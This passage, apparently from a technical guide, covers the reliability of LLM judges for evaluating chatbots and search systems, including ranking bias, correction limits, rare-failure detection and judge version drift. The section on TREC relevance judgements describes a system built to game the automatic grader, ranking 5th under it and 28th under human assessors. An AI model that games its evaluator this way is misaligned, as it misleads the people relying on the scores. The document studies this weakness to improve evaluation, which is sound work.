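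## Comparing systems, including ones stronger than the judge

The company may care more about which of two chatbots to release than about exact pass rates. Suppose people would pass 80% of chatbot A's conversations and 84% of chatbot B's. If the judge's bias is +6 points on both, the judge reports 86% and 90%. Both figures are too high, but B still leads by 4 points. If the bias is +6 points on A and only +1 on B, the judge reports 86% and 85%, and the company releases the worse chatbot.

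The two biases don't have to be identical for the ranking to be correct, as long as the difference between them favours the worse chatbot by less than the true gap, which is 4 points here. The ranking can be wrong when the judge makes different mistakes on each chatbot, for example because it prefers text from its own model family. Fiedler's judges did this on biology questions and ranked the worse model higher.

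### What raw agreement guarantees

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, work out how much bias a given level of raw agreement allows. If agreement is r, the judge disagrees with people on a share 1 − r of the items. Each disagreement is either a false pass, which raises the system's score, or a false fail, which lowers it. So

judge bias = share of false passes − share of false fails,

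and the two shares add up to 1 − r. If every mistake is a false pass, the bias is +(1 − r). If every mistake is a false fail, it is −(1 − r).

In the worst case, the judge makes only false fails on the better system and only false passes on the worse one. These errors can hide a gap of up to 2(1 − r), where r is the judge's agreement rate. At 90% agreement, that is 20 points. For example, a chatbot with a true score of 85% could get 75%, while one with a true score of 70% gets 80%. Leading models often differ by only a few points. To guarantee the correct order of two systems 2 points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99% on each.

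Few real judges are purely strict on one system and purely lenient on another, so most rankings are more reliable than this one. But the company can't tell from an agreement figure which kind of judge it has. It can find out by counting false passes and false fails separately for each chatbot.

High agreement isn't necessary for a correct ranking either. Dorner and colleagues built an artificial judge for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It gave the right answer 60% of the time and a random wrong answer otherwise, and it still ranked the models almost perfectly. With four options, its random mistake matches a model's wrong answer one time in three, so a model with accuracy b gets a score of about

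0.6b + 0.13(1 − b).

Models with 80% and 90% accuracy would score about 51% and 55%. Those scores are useless as measures of accuracy, but with enough questions they rank the models correctly, because the judge's mistakes don't depend on which model it is marking.

### How a weaker judge can reverse a ranking

A judge's mistakes are often related to the system's answers, and Dorner and colleagues prove that the judge can then rank systems in exactly the reverse of their true order. In their proof, the judge answers each yes-or-no question itself and marks a system right if their answers match. Every system is strictly better than the judge, meaning it gets right everything the judge does, plus some questions the judge gets wrong.

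Suppose the judge is right on 80% of the questions. All the systems match it there and earn 80 points. On the other 20%, a system that gives the right answer contradicts the judge and loses the mark. A system that is wrong must have given the same wrong answer as the judge, since there are only two options, so it gains the mark. The reported score is therefore

judge's accuracy + (1 − system's accuracy).

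| True accuracy | Right answers marked right | Wrong answers marked right | Reported score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 80% | 15% | 95% |
| 90% | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| 95% | 80% | 5% | 85% |

A flawless system would score 80%, and a copy of the judge would score 100%.

Two demonstrations on MMLU show a milder version of this, though with models that are now old. In the first, GPT-4, which had 84% accuracy, graded Claude Sonnet and a set of imaginary improved versions that the team made by changing some of Claude's wrong answers to right ones. Each change lowered a version's score if GPT-4 had made the same mistake, and the ranking based on GPT-4's labels was badly out of order. In the second, Llama 3 70B, with 79% accuracy, graded the ten models that led a public MMLU leaderboard in July 2024. Its labels changed their order a lot but didn't fully reverse it.

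Newer judges make fewer mistakes, but the problem remains if the systems they mark have improved too. The proof needs two conditions that real tests meet only partly. The first is that when the judge and the system are both wrong, they give the same answer. With four options, their wrong answers can differ, so the judge marks a mistake as correct less often. The second is that the system does at least as well as the judge on every item, but real systems get some questions wrong that a weaker judge gets right. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when one classifier beats another, it tends to be better on nearly every item, which makes the second condition more plausible.

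### Why correction saves at most half the human labels

The company could remove the bias by having people label some of each chatbot's conversations and applying a correction such as PPI. However, the main theorem in the same paper shows that if the judge agrees with people no more often than the system succeeds, an unbiased correction can at most halve the number of randomly sampled human labels needed for the same precision.

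By the earlier formula for planning human labels, unlimited judge labels make each human label worth

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ² is the R² used there. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased correction can do better on pass-or-fail labels.

Take a system that is right on 90% of questions and a judge that agrees with people 90% of the time and never passes a wrong answer:

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
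| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Really right** | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| **Really wrong** | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Half of the judge's fails are mistakes, because it makes as many mistakes as the system does. The human labels have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The answers the judge passes are all correct, so their labels have no variance. The fifth it fails are equally likely to be right or wrong, so their labels have a variance of 0.25. The remaining variance is therefore 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the judge accounts for 0.04 of the 0.09. That makes ρ² 0.44, so each human label used with the judge is as informative as 1.8 labels without it.

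This is the most favourable split of the judge's ten mistakes. If five are false passes and five are false fails, ρ² drops to 0.20 and each label is worth about 1.25. If all ten are false passes, the judge passes everything and adds no information, although its agreement is still 90%.

The general proof follows the same steps. As long as the judge is no more accurate than the system, the variance left over can't be less than half the system's error rate. For a system with success rate b, the total variance is b(1 − b), so

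ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2b).

This gives 0.44 at b = 0.9 and rises toward 0.5 as the system approaches perfection. The limit still applies to a better judge if the systems improve at the same pace.

The limit applies when the judge makes more mistakes than the system it evaluates, which includes much more ordinary cases than the "frontier" in the paper's title suggests. The company's judge for factual errors is wrong on 10% of conversations, while the chatbot makes an error in only 5%, so the limit applies even if the judge is a far more capable model. Safety evaluations will often be in the same position because the failures they test for are rare.

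To compare a chatbot that has an 85% pass rate with one that has 88%, the company needs human labels on about 1,000 random outputs from each to get a margin of error of 3 points on the difference. A judge no more accurate than the chatbots could at best cut that to about 500 each. The company can reduce the number slightly further by choosing the correction weights for both chatbots together, since some errors cancel in the difference. Dorner and colleagues warn that choosing weights separately for each pair can produce a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

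**Measured savings.** The savings in their experiments were mostly well below the limit:

- On MMLU, each human label was worth less than two in every combination except when the strongest judges marked Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The figure stayed below two even in other cases where the judge was better than the system.
- On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it. These figures leave out ties, which are a large part of the disagreement on that benchmark, so the real savings are probably smaller.
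- On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it stayed below two even when the strongest model in the test judged the weakest.

Using the judge's confidence instead of a pass or fail helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, each label was worth slightly more than two when evaluating a model 5% less accurate than the judge, but less than two when evaluating the stronger Claude 3.5.

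When the systems are strictly better than the judge, as in the reversal proof, the limit is far lower. Each human label is then worth at most 1.125 labels used without the judge. For the system with 90% accuracy in that example, the figure is about 1.01, so the company gains almost nothing by using the judge.

### Ways around the limit

The theorem assumes that people label a random sample. Using the judge's labels to choose which items people check can do better, as the company's factual-error example shows. Without a judge, it would take about 2,800 random human labels to match the company's 1,000 labels, split evenly between flagged and unflagged conversations. Each of the company's labels is therefore worth about 2.8 random ones, even though the judge makes twice as many mistakes as the chatbot. Dorner and colleagues tried dividing MMLU by subject and rarely found more than a twofold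 gain, but a question's subject is a much weaker predictor of a wrong answer than the judge's verdict.

The more important assumption is that the judge agrees with people no more often than the system succeeds. This is reasonable when the judge has to solve the problem itself. It can be wrong when judging is easier than answering, such as when the judge has a reference answer, a detailed rubric, or tools that can run code. The same model might solve 80% of a set of problems but grade 98% of the answers correctly when given the answer key.

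If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, with ε below 1, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε. For a system with 90% accuracy and a judge with 98% agreement, ε is 0.2 and the limit is 10. If the judge's two mistakes per 100 answers are both false fails, the actual value is about 5.4, which would be a large saving. Uncorrected scores would still be unsafe for close comparisons, because 98% agreement could in principle hide a gap of 4 points.

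A Chinese legal benchmark shows that a good rubric can help a judge rank systems. For *LEXRUBRIC*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had legal experts write 12,337 yes-or-no criteria for 649 open-ended questions. (These are not the Chen and colleagues who tested correction methods.) The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, used the criteria to check answers from 18 systems, including some much larger models. It agreed with three experts on 79% of individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.59. By the worst-case rule, that level of agreement could hide a gap of about 40 points. Yet on average the judge ordered 90% of the pairs among six systems the same way an expert did.

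Six systems make only 15 pairs, and their scores ranged from 56% to 75%, so most of those pairs were easy to rank. Three other judges ranked all 18 systems in almost the same order, but judges can share a bias. The top two systems were 0.09 points apart, with a 95% interval from −1.06 to 1.25. That interval accounts only for chance in which questions were in the benchmark. It would not reflect the judge being one point more lenient towards one of the two systems.

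The rubrics also shifted human work from marking to preparation more than they reduced it. Writing them and the reference answers cost about $154,000. The team can reuse both for every new system, which is an advantage over labelling each system's answers from scratch. But the rubrics made human marking cheap too, and three experts scored the six systems on 50 questions for about $221.

### Rankings that hold when scores do not

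The company should therefore check a judge's scores and its rankings separately. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three prompts: one without guidance, one with reasoning steps written by a legal expert, and one with steps the model had extracted from the Court's official guide. Three law students and three LLM judges, all given the Court's own reasoning as a reference, rated how thoroughly each analysis covered the steps, from 1 to 5.

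| Prompt | Students' average | Judges' average | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guidance | 3.95 | 3.61 | −0.34 |
| Expert's steps | 4.45 | 4.13 | −0.32 |
| Steps from the guide | 4.22 | 4.00 | −0.22 |

The judges were stricter than the students by a similar amount for each prompt. Their bias varied by only 0.12 between prompts, less than the smallest gap in the students' ratings (0.23), so they ranked the prompts in the same order as the students. Each judge also produced this order on its own.

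The judges did badly on individual analyses, where their scores had correlations of 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent but not a valid substitute for people. That seems right for grading a single analysis, though the students' ratings were a poor standard to test the judges against. Nearly all the ratings were near the top of the scale, and the students agreed little with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.09).

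The matching order is encouraging but limited evidence. Three prompts can be ranked in only six orders, so a judge has a one in six chance of matching by luck. The study also compared prompts for a single model, and the expert's prompt listed the steps that the raters were looking for. Comparing models from several developers would give a judge more opportunities to be biased.

### The dispute over relevance judgements

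Search engine researchers have debated this in the most detail. To compare search systems, they need to know which passages are relevant to each query. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards agency NIST, trained assessors have made these judgements for decades.

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an LLM could replace human assessors at TREC 2024. The researchers' tool, UMBRELA, asks GPT-4o to grade a passage's relevance to a query from 0 to 3. They scored 77 sets of search results from 19 teams on 27 queries, once with the assessors' grades and once with UMBRELA's. The two resulting rankings had a Kendall's τ (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) of 0.89, so they disagreed on about 5% of pairs. The researchers concluded that UMBRELA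 can replace human assessors when the goal is to rank search systems.

The overall rankings agreed even though UMBRELA and the assessors often graded passages differently. Of the 332 passages judged for an average query, the assessors called 172 irrelevant and UMBRELA only 108. When systems were ranked on one query at a time, the average τ between the two rankings was just 0.55. Averaging over 27 queries cancelled much of the disagreement, and UMBRELA's leniency evidently affected most systems in similar ways.

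Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reject the conclusion that LLM judgments can replace human ones. Weak systems had raised the overall correlation between UMBRELA's ranking and the human assessors' ranking. Among the 20 best systems, τ was only 0.51, so the two rankings disagreed on the order of about a quarter of pairs. The system that UMBRELA ranked first was fifth in the human assessors' ranking.

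Some of that disagreement would occur between any two sets of grades. Systems of similar quality are hard to rank with 27 queries, and a second group of human assessors might have disagreed with the first nearly as often. Upadhyay and colleagues didn't have the time or money to collect a second set of human grades, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from UMBRELA.

The more serious objection is that a system can use the judge to rank its own results. Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo entered a system designed to exploit automatic grading. It collected the best passages from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade and compare them, and ranked them accordingly. The system placed 5th under UMBRELA's automatic grades and 28th under the human assessors' grades.

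Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. Clarke and Dietz took the submitted results and re-sorted each set by UMBRELA's grades. This improved the results according to the human assessors, so an honest developer would have good reason to do it. But UMBRELA could no longer measure them properly:

| | Original systems | Re-sorted with UMBRELA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| τ among the top 60 systems | 0.84 | 0.63 |
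| Pairs in the opposite order | 8% | 18% |
| τ among the top 20 systems | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Twelve of the re-sorted systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 on the human assessors' grades. The simulation is deliberately extreme, because it used the same UMBRELA grades to sort the results and to score them. A system using a different model or prompt would gain less. A second entry from the Waterloo team re-sorted a standard set of results with a similar prompt. It rose from 7th to 3rd on UMBRELA's grades, but also from 9th to 4th on the assessors' grades, so most of that gain was real.

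This also limits the argument that judging is easier than answering. If the judge's advantage comes from a prompt or a tool, a developer can remove that advantage by building the same thing into the system. A reference answer or rubric that the system never sees is safer, though Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that even a secret rubric stops helping if a model can guess its contents. If the company uses its judge to pick the best of several draft replies, it should expect the judge's scores to rise more than quality does, and should compare the old and new chatbots using human labels.

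People with a range of views wrote that paper, including Clarke and Nick Craswell, one of UMBRELA's creators. It quotes Ian Soboroff of NIST, a co-author of the 2024 study, who objects that using a model's labels as the truth sets the model "as a ceiling on performance". The reversal proof is an exact case of this, because its flawless system scored lower than a copy of the judge. The paper also cites dialogue research in which automatic measures ranked systems perfectly while their correlation with human labels on single items ranged from 0.12 to 0.61. A perfect ranking of last year's systems is therefore weak evidence that a measure will rank next year's correctly, since they may make different mistakes.

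Dietz and colleagues accept LLM judgements in research if someone has recently checked them against real users' judgements, other measures support them, and researchers can show that the judge has not influenced the systems it marks. These conditions are sensible, but the last will be hard to meet as more search systems include language models.

Another option is to keep the human grades and use a model only to fill the gaps. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for each query on one assessor's grades. With about 128 grades per query, these models gave more reliable system rankings than prompted LLM judges. Because each model learns one person's view of one query, a developer can't get the same judge simply by prompting an LLM. The method is less useful when relevant passages are rare,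 and the team chose queries with at least 50 or 100 of them.

TREC's human assessors still graded relevance in the 2025 RAG track, as Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) describe in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*. The 2025 edition added a task in which teams submit their own relevance grades, and the organisers use Cohen's kappa to compare automatic labels with human ones.

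## Finding rare failures and deciding single cases

An average can be accurate even when many labels are wrong, because some errors cancel and a correction can remove most of the rest. Neither helps when the company has to act on a single conversation. Suppose the company now looks for serious failures, such as a reply that ignores a user's talk of self-harm, and 200 of the 200,000 conversations contain one. "Positive" now means "serious failure", and the judge is very good, with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

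| | Judge: failure | Judge: no failure | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Really a failure** | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| **Really no failure** | 1,998 | 197,802 | 199,800 |
| **Total** | 2,188 | 197,812 | 200,000 |

The judge is right on 99% of conversations, but only 190 of its 2,188 flags are right, or about 9%.

If the company knows the judge's error rates, it can still estimate the overall failure rate. The judge flags 1.094% of conversations, and the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a failure rate of (0.01094 − 0.01) / 0.94 = 0.1%. But the correction subtracts about 2,000 false flags from the total without identifying any of them, so each flagged conversation still has only a 9% chance of being a failure. The company would also have to know the specificity very precisely. If it were 99.1% instead of 99%, the judge would flag about 1,988 conversations, and a correction that assumed 99% would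 give a rate slightly below zero.

Perfect sensitivity would barely improve the share of flags that are correct, since only 200 of 2,198 would be. Raising specificity to 99.9% would make about half of them correct. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) at the image-sharing site Pinterest make the same calculation in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* and write their judge's prompts mainly to keep false positives down.

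Ten out of eleven automatic alerts based on these flags would be false, but the judge works very well as a filter if staff read the flagged conversations first. Reading all 2,188 of them at five minutes each takes about 180 hours and turns up 190 failures. Finding that many by reading conversations at random would take nearly 16,000 hours.

### How MagicSchool cut its false alarms

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, had far too many false flags for its analysts to read. Over six months its judges had reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model failed to confirm 94% of them. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe how the company reworked 21 of its judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandled student safety, unearned praise or a reply that breaks off. They made three changes:

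- **Unanimous panels.** One model judges the same reply up to five times with the same rubric, and the system flags the reply only if every run fails it. The first pass ends the process, so most replies need only about one call.
- **A model for each criterion.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on most questions of tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 on structure and maths. Claude Haiku 4.5 handles one criterion cheaply.
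- **Softer rubrics.** Depending on the criterion, a failure now has to be unambiguous, dominate the reply, or show in the reply as a whole instead of in one item on a checklist. The old rubric for flattery failed a reply that contained three phrases of praise close together. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must visibly crowd out the teaching.

On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88. The team confirmed 24 of the old flags and 43 of the new ones, so the share of correct flags rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The judge for shallow answers had raised especially many false flags. It flagged 55% of the test cases before the changes and 0.12% after.

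The improvement is smaller for the failures that matter most. Thirty of the 43 confirmed flags were for malformed or cut-off replies, which are easy to verify. The other 19 judges raised 58 flags, and only 13 of those (22%) were right, though that is still far better than 0.6%.

The softer rubrics probably accounted for most of the improvement. Rohlfs and colleagues didn't test each change separately, but their logs support this, and five of the 21 judges don't use a panel. In an early trial on three critical criteria, going from one run to three cut the flags by only about 40%. Most false alarms must therefore have recurred on every run, because the model consistently misread the reply or the rubric, and adding runs can't fix that.

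Requiring unanimity also makes a judge miss more failures. If it catches a borderline failure 80% of the time and the runs are independent, all five runs will catch it only 33% of the time. MagicSchool accepts this because separate safeguards work in real time. Rohlfs and colleagues say the rule would be wrong for front-line moderation.

The 49% is also probably optimistic for new conversations, because the team tuned its judges on the same 2,482 cases. The two audits also differed in that people checked all 88 new flags by hand, while the team used fixed rules to dismiss many of the 4,002 old ones.

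The reworked judges caught all 570 cases in a set of severe failures. This is a useful check that the softer rubrics still catch blatant failures, but it doesn't show how many natural failures the judges might miss. The team invented every case, made each one unambiguous and dropped the borderline ones. For most criteria, it also dropped cases on which LLM judges disagreed with people, which removed cases a judge was likely to miss. Finally, it rejected any version of a critical judge that missed a single severe case, so judges for those criteria had to catch every case to be chosen.

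Some criteria had only 12 severe cases, so a judge that caught all 12 could still have a true capture rate as low as 73.5%. Natural failures can also be much subtler. In one test conversation, a student mentioned during schoolwork that they had written a note the night before. The chatbot ignored this, and some candidate judges passed its reply.

### Reading a sample of what the judge passed

To find out what its judge misses, the company has to read conversations the judge didn't flag. Suppose staff read a random 3,000 of the 197,812 and find no failures. If the share of failures in the 197,812 were p, the chance of finding none would be about (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/3,000, so the 95% upper limit on p is about 0.1%.

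The upper limit of 0.1% allows for nearly 200 missed failures among the 197,812 conversations. After 250 hours of reading, the company still couldn't rule out that the judge misses as many failures as it catches. The true number of misses is 10, and a sample of 3,000 would contain none of them 86% of the time. If there were 100, the sample would still contain none 22% of the time. To get the upper limit down to 20, staff would have to read more than 27,000 conversations without finding a failure.

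Lawyers have the same problem when they search millions of documents for the ones relevant to a case. They call the share of relevant documents in the unreviewed pile "elusion". Estimating sensitivity to within 5 points takes a random sample containing about 385 relevant documents, according to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021). If 1% of documents are relevant, someone has to read about 38,500 of them. At the company's rate of 0.1%, someone would have to read about 385,000 conversations, almost twice as many as the company has.

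Yang and colleagues also describe an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of 2 percentage points on elusion. That margin would be useless to the company, because 2% of its unflagged conversations is almost 4,000.

All these limits assume that the readers recognise failures. Someone who knows that the judge passed a conversation may skim it. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that if reviewers know or can guess how someone previously coded a document, nobody can put a bound on the resulting error. The company should therefore mix flagged and unflagged conversations and hide the judge's labels. Including flagged conversations also helps avoid overestimating sensitivity. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from an association of legal document specialists, cautions that this can happen when reviewers sample only the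 unreviewed pile. For example, staff may have wrongly confirmed some of the flags, which would inflate the count of failures caught.

### Sampling by risk

When failures are rare, nearly all the conversations in a random sample are harmless. Pinterest samples risky content more heavily to measure what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. An existing safety model gives each item a risk score, and the item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by that score. An LLM labels the sampled items, and people check some of the labels. The estimate then weights the items to correct for the uneven sampling. Over a year of daily use, this sampling method put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as selecting by views alone.

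The estimate is unbiased even with a poor risk score, as long as every item has a known chance of selection above zero. Dobi and colleagues add a small constant to each score to ensure this. A poor score does make the estimate noisier, and in their simulation a badly degraded one widened the margin of error by 63%. Relying too heavily on the score also widens the margin. Raising the score to the fourth power made the margin nearly three times as wide as using the score itself, because the few low-risk items in the sample then carried very large weights.

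A type of failure with only a small chance of being selected may never appear in the sample. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tests methods that make a model's failures more common in the sample and then reweight them. When the sample covered few of the failures the model produced, the estimates were far below the true count. Sometimes they were far above it, because a single appearance of one rare failure accounted for the whole estimate.

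Risk sampling is therefore better at finding failures than at ruling them out. If staff read 2,000 of the 20,000 riskiest unflagged conversations and 1,000 of the other 177,812, and again find nothing, there could still be about 530 missed failures, all in the low-risk group. With a plain random sample of the same size and no failures found, the limit would be nearly 200. The company can lower the limit from risk sampling only by assuming that low-risk conversations hardly ever contain failures, which it has checked by reading just 1,000 of them.

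### Sending uncertain cases to people

Another way to save reading time is to let the judge decide the cases where its confidence is high and send people the rest. The difficulty is choosing the confidence threshold. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a method for judges that compare two answers. It guarantees that, among the pairs the judge decides, the judge agrees with the human majority at least as often as a chosen target, say 90%.

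1. **Label a random sample.** People label a few hundred pairs (500 in the main experiments), and the judge labels the same ones with a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. **Start with a strict cut-off.** Among the pairs where the judge's confidence is above, say, 0.999, count how often it disagrees with people and calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate.
3. **Lower the cut-off step by step,** and keep the last one before the upper limit rises above 10%.

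For example, suppose 200 pairs are above a cut-off of 0.9, and the judge is wrong on 10 of them. The disagreement rate is 5%, with an upper limit just under 8%, so 0.9 is acceptable. At 0.8 there are 300 pairs and 24 errors. The rate is 8%, but the upper limit is 10.4%, so 0.8 is too low. The sample may still contain unusually few errors, so the guarantee has a small chance of failing, which the user sets in advance. Jung and colleagues set this chance at 10%.

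The method also needs a sensible measure of confidence, because models tend to overstate their confidence when asked for it directly. Jung and colleagues show the judge examples of several annotators' past choices, ask it to predict what each would choose, and average the predictions. This roughly halved the gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people.

One test of the method used votes from Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85% agreement with people. GPT-4 reached only 78% when it judged every pair. In the test, a cheap model judged first, stronger models took the pairs on which its confidence was low, and the system abstained if GPT-4's confidence was low too. The system decided 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Setting GPT-4's confidence cut-off where observed agreement reached 85%, with no allowance for chance, met the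 target in only 54% of splits. In a separate check, people disagreed with each other more on the pairs where the system abstained, so it seems to have abstained on the more ambiguous pairs.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled pairs and the new ones are random draws from the same source. Jung and colleagues tested a violation of this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others, and the system still met its targets more than 90% of the time. This is encouraging, but the questions still came from the same website, and a new type of user or a redesigned product could be a much bigger change.

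The guarantee is nearly useless for rare failures because it covers overall agreement. A judge that confidently passes all 200,000 conversations agrees with people on 99.9% of them and sends none for human review. The company could set a separate cut-off for passes, but to show that fewer than 0.01% of them are wrong, people would have to label about 30,000 and find no failures. It makes more sense for staff to read every flagged conversation and then work through the passes with the lowest confidence.

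Escalating to another model is a weaker safeguard than escalating to a person. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that when a cheap decision model was most confident and still wrong, LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 81% to 93% of the time, compared with the 34% to 64% expected if their errors were independent. A system that escalates only uncertain cases would also never send these confident mistakes to the second model.

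More evidence may help in cases where a second opinion doesn't. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge first searches the web and abstains only if it is still uncertain. This suits factual errors, but the paper's tests leave out the cases marked for human review. When the company reports a failure rate, it has to include the human labels for those cases, because hard cases probably contain more failures than easy ones.

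### Conformal prediction intervals

For scores, a method called conformal prediction puts a range around each of the judge's scores that should contain the human score. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. People score a random sample of conversations that the judge has also scored. Say there are 99, with tone rated from 1 to 10.
2. For each conversation, the company takes the distance between the two scores and sorts the distances from smallest to largest.
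3. For 90% coverage with n conversations, it picks the distance at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Here that is the 90th.
4. If the 90th distance is 2 points, every new score gets a range of 2 points either way, so a 6 becomes 4 to 8.

If the new conversation comes from the same source as the other 99, its distance is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds however bad the judge is, but a bad judge produces wide ranges.

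The 90% is an average over all the conversations that might come up. If the company calibrates three criteria together, the ranges could contain the human score 99% of the time on two of them and 72% of the time on tone, and the average would still be 90%. Calibrating tone separately fixes this, but the 90% is then an average over all conversations scored for tone. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. Similarly, the company's ranges could miss the human score on all 200 serious failures without visibly changing the average, because those failures are only 0.1% of its conversations.

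A better method can't remove this limitation entirely. Earlier work cited by Barber and colleagues proves that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee coverage for every individual case unless its ranges are infinitely wide on average. On a scale from 1 to 10, that amounts to a range covering the whole scale. Barber and colleagues show that even a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage for every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of the cases, requires ranges about as wide as those needed for 99.5% coverage overall.

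The company can still check groups it cares about, if it has enough labels in each. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general test, which trains a classifier to predict where the ranges will miss. If the classifier does better than assuming the same miss rate everywhere, coverage is uneven.

**Results on summaries.** Two teams tried conformal prediction on the SummEval news summaries, which people rated from 1 to 5, and got nearly opposite results. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) found that 90% ranges for fluency and factual consistency covered almost the whole scale, while those for relevance covered about three of the five scores. They concluded that judges are unreliable on fluency and consistency. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025)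 found their narrowest ranges on those same two criteria. With GPT-4o mini, which both teams tested, one of their best methods gave ranges 0.7 points wide for consistency and 0.9 for fluency.

The difference probably comes from how the teams built the ranges. GPT-4o mini's fluency scores differed from people's by about 2 points on average. Gupta and Kumar centred each range on the judge's own score, so the range had to be wide enough to reach the human score. Sheng and colleagues first fitted a model relating the judge's output to human scores, which removes a consistent bias. A wide range can therefore mean that the judge is consistently too strict, which is much easier to fix than random error.

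Gupta and Kumar suggest accepting scores with narrow ranges and considering human review for those with the widest. Wider ranges went with larger errors across all their judges and criteria (a correlation of 0.58), but within a single criterion the correlation was only between −0.01 and 0.34. Low correlations are expected here because the method adds the same distance to every score from a given judge on a given criterion, and the width changes only where the range would extend past the end of the scale. The width therefore mostly identifies difficult criteria and is little help in choosing which summaries to send to a person.

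The promised coverage also needs checking. Sheng and colleagues tested seven methods on sets of about 200 reasoning problems, and the lowest coverage with GPT-4o mini was 69%, against a target of 90%. They attribute this to the small samples, but the basic method already allows for sample size. Some of the more elaborate versions may have failed to meet its conditions, for instance by fitting and calibrating on the same items.

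A narrow range with the right coverage can still be useless for finding failures. Most of SummEval's factual consistency ratings are top scores, so a range that always sat at the top of the scale would be very narrow and nearly always right, but wrong about every summary with a serious error.

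## Keeping a judge valid after it is deployed

Every correction and guarantee so far assumes that the labelled sample still resembles what the judge is reading. After deployment, the company can check this with two sets of human labels. People label a fixed set of conversations once, and the judge rescores it regularly. People also label a fresh random sample every week.

| What changes | Does the fixed set show it? | Does the fresh sample show it? |
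| --- | --- | --- |
| The provider changes the judge model | Yes | Yes, but mixed with other causes |
| The chatbot improves or changes style | No | Yes |
| Users bring new topics or languages | No | Yes, if enough of them are in the sample |
| The company revises the criterion | Only after people relabel it | Only if people label by the new version |
| Developers tune the chatbot on the judge's verdicts | No | Yes |

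### When the provider changes the judge

A newer version of a judge can be more lenient than the old one, though many teams expect it to be stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open-weight judges on the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was slightly stricter than Gemma 3 on average, though that could be chance. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though its written comments were still specific to each one.

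If a team had used the scores to pick the top 30% of proposals, the new version would have changed 37% of the selection with Qwen, 39% with Gemma and 59% with Mistral. Running the same version twice also changes the selection, and this noise explains most of the change with Qwen and Mistral. The new version accounts for only 12 percentage points of the change with Qwen and 14 with Mistral, but 35 with Gemma. Gemma's average score moved the least of the three because the new version was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so a team that compared only averages would have missed the new version's largest effect on the selection.

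Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls on a small fixed set before a new judge goes live:

1. **Do more than half the scores land on one value, or can the judge barely tell sound items from flawed ones?** If so, don't use it.
2. **Does the order of items change more than it does between two runs of the same version?** If so, rescore the old items or keep the old judge.
3. **Do more than 10% of items cross the pass mark because scores have moved up or down?** If so, adjust the new scores.

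When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, 12.5% of the fixed items crossed the threshold, so an adjustment was needed under the check. On a larger set, 33% crossed it, and the adjustment reduced this only to 19%. The check can catch a broken judge, but it can badly understate how much the results will change.

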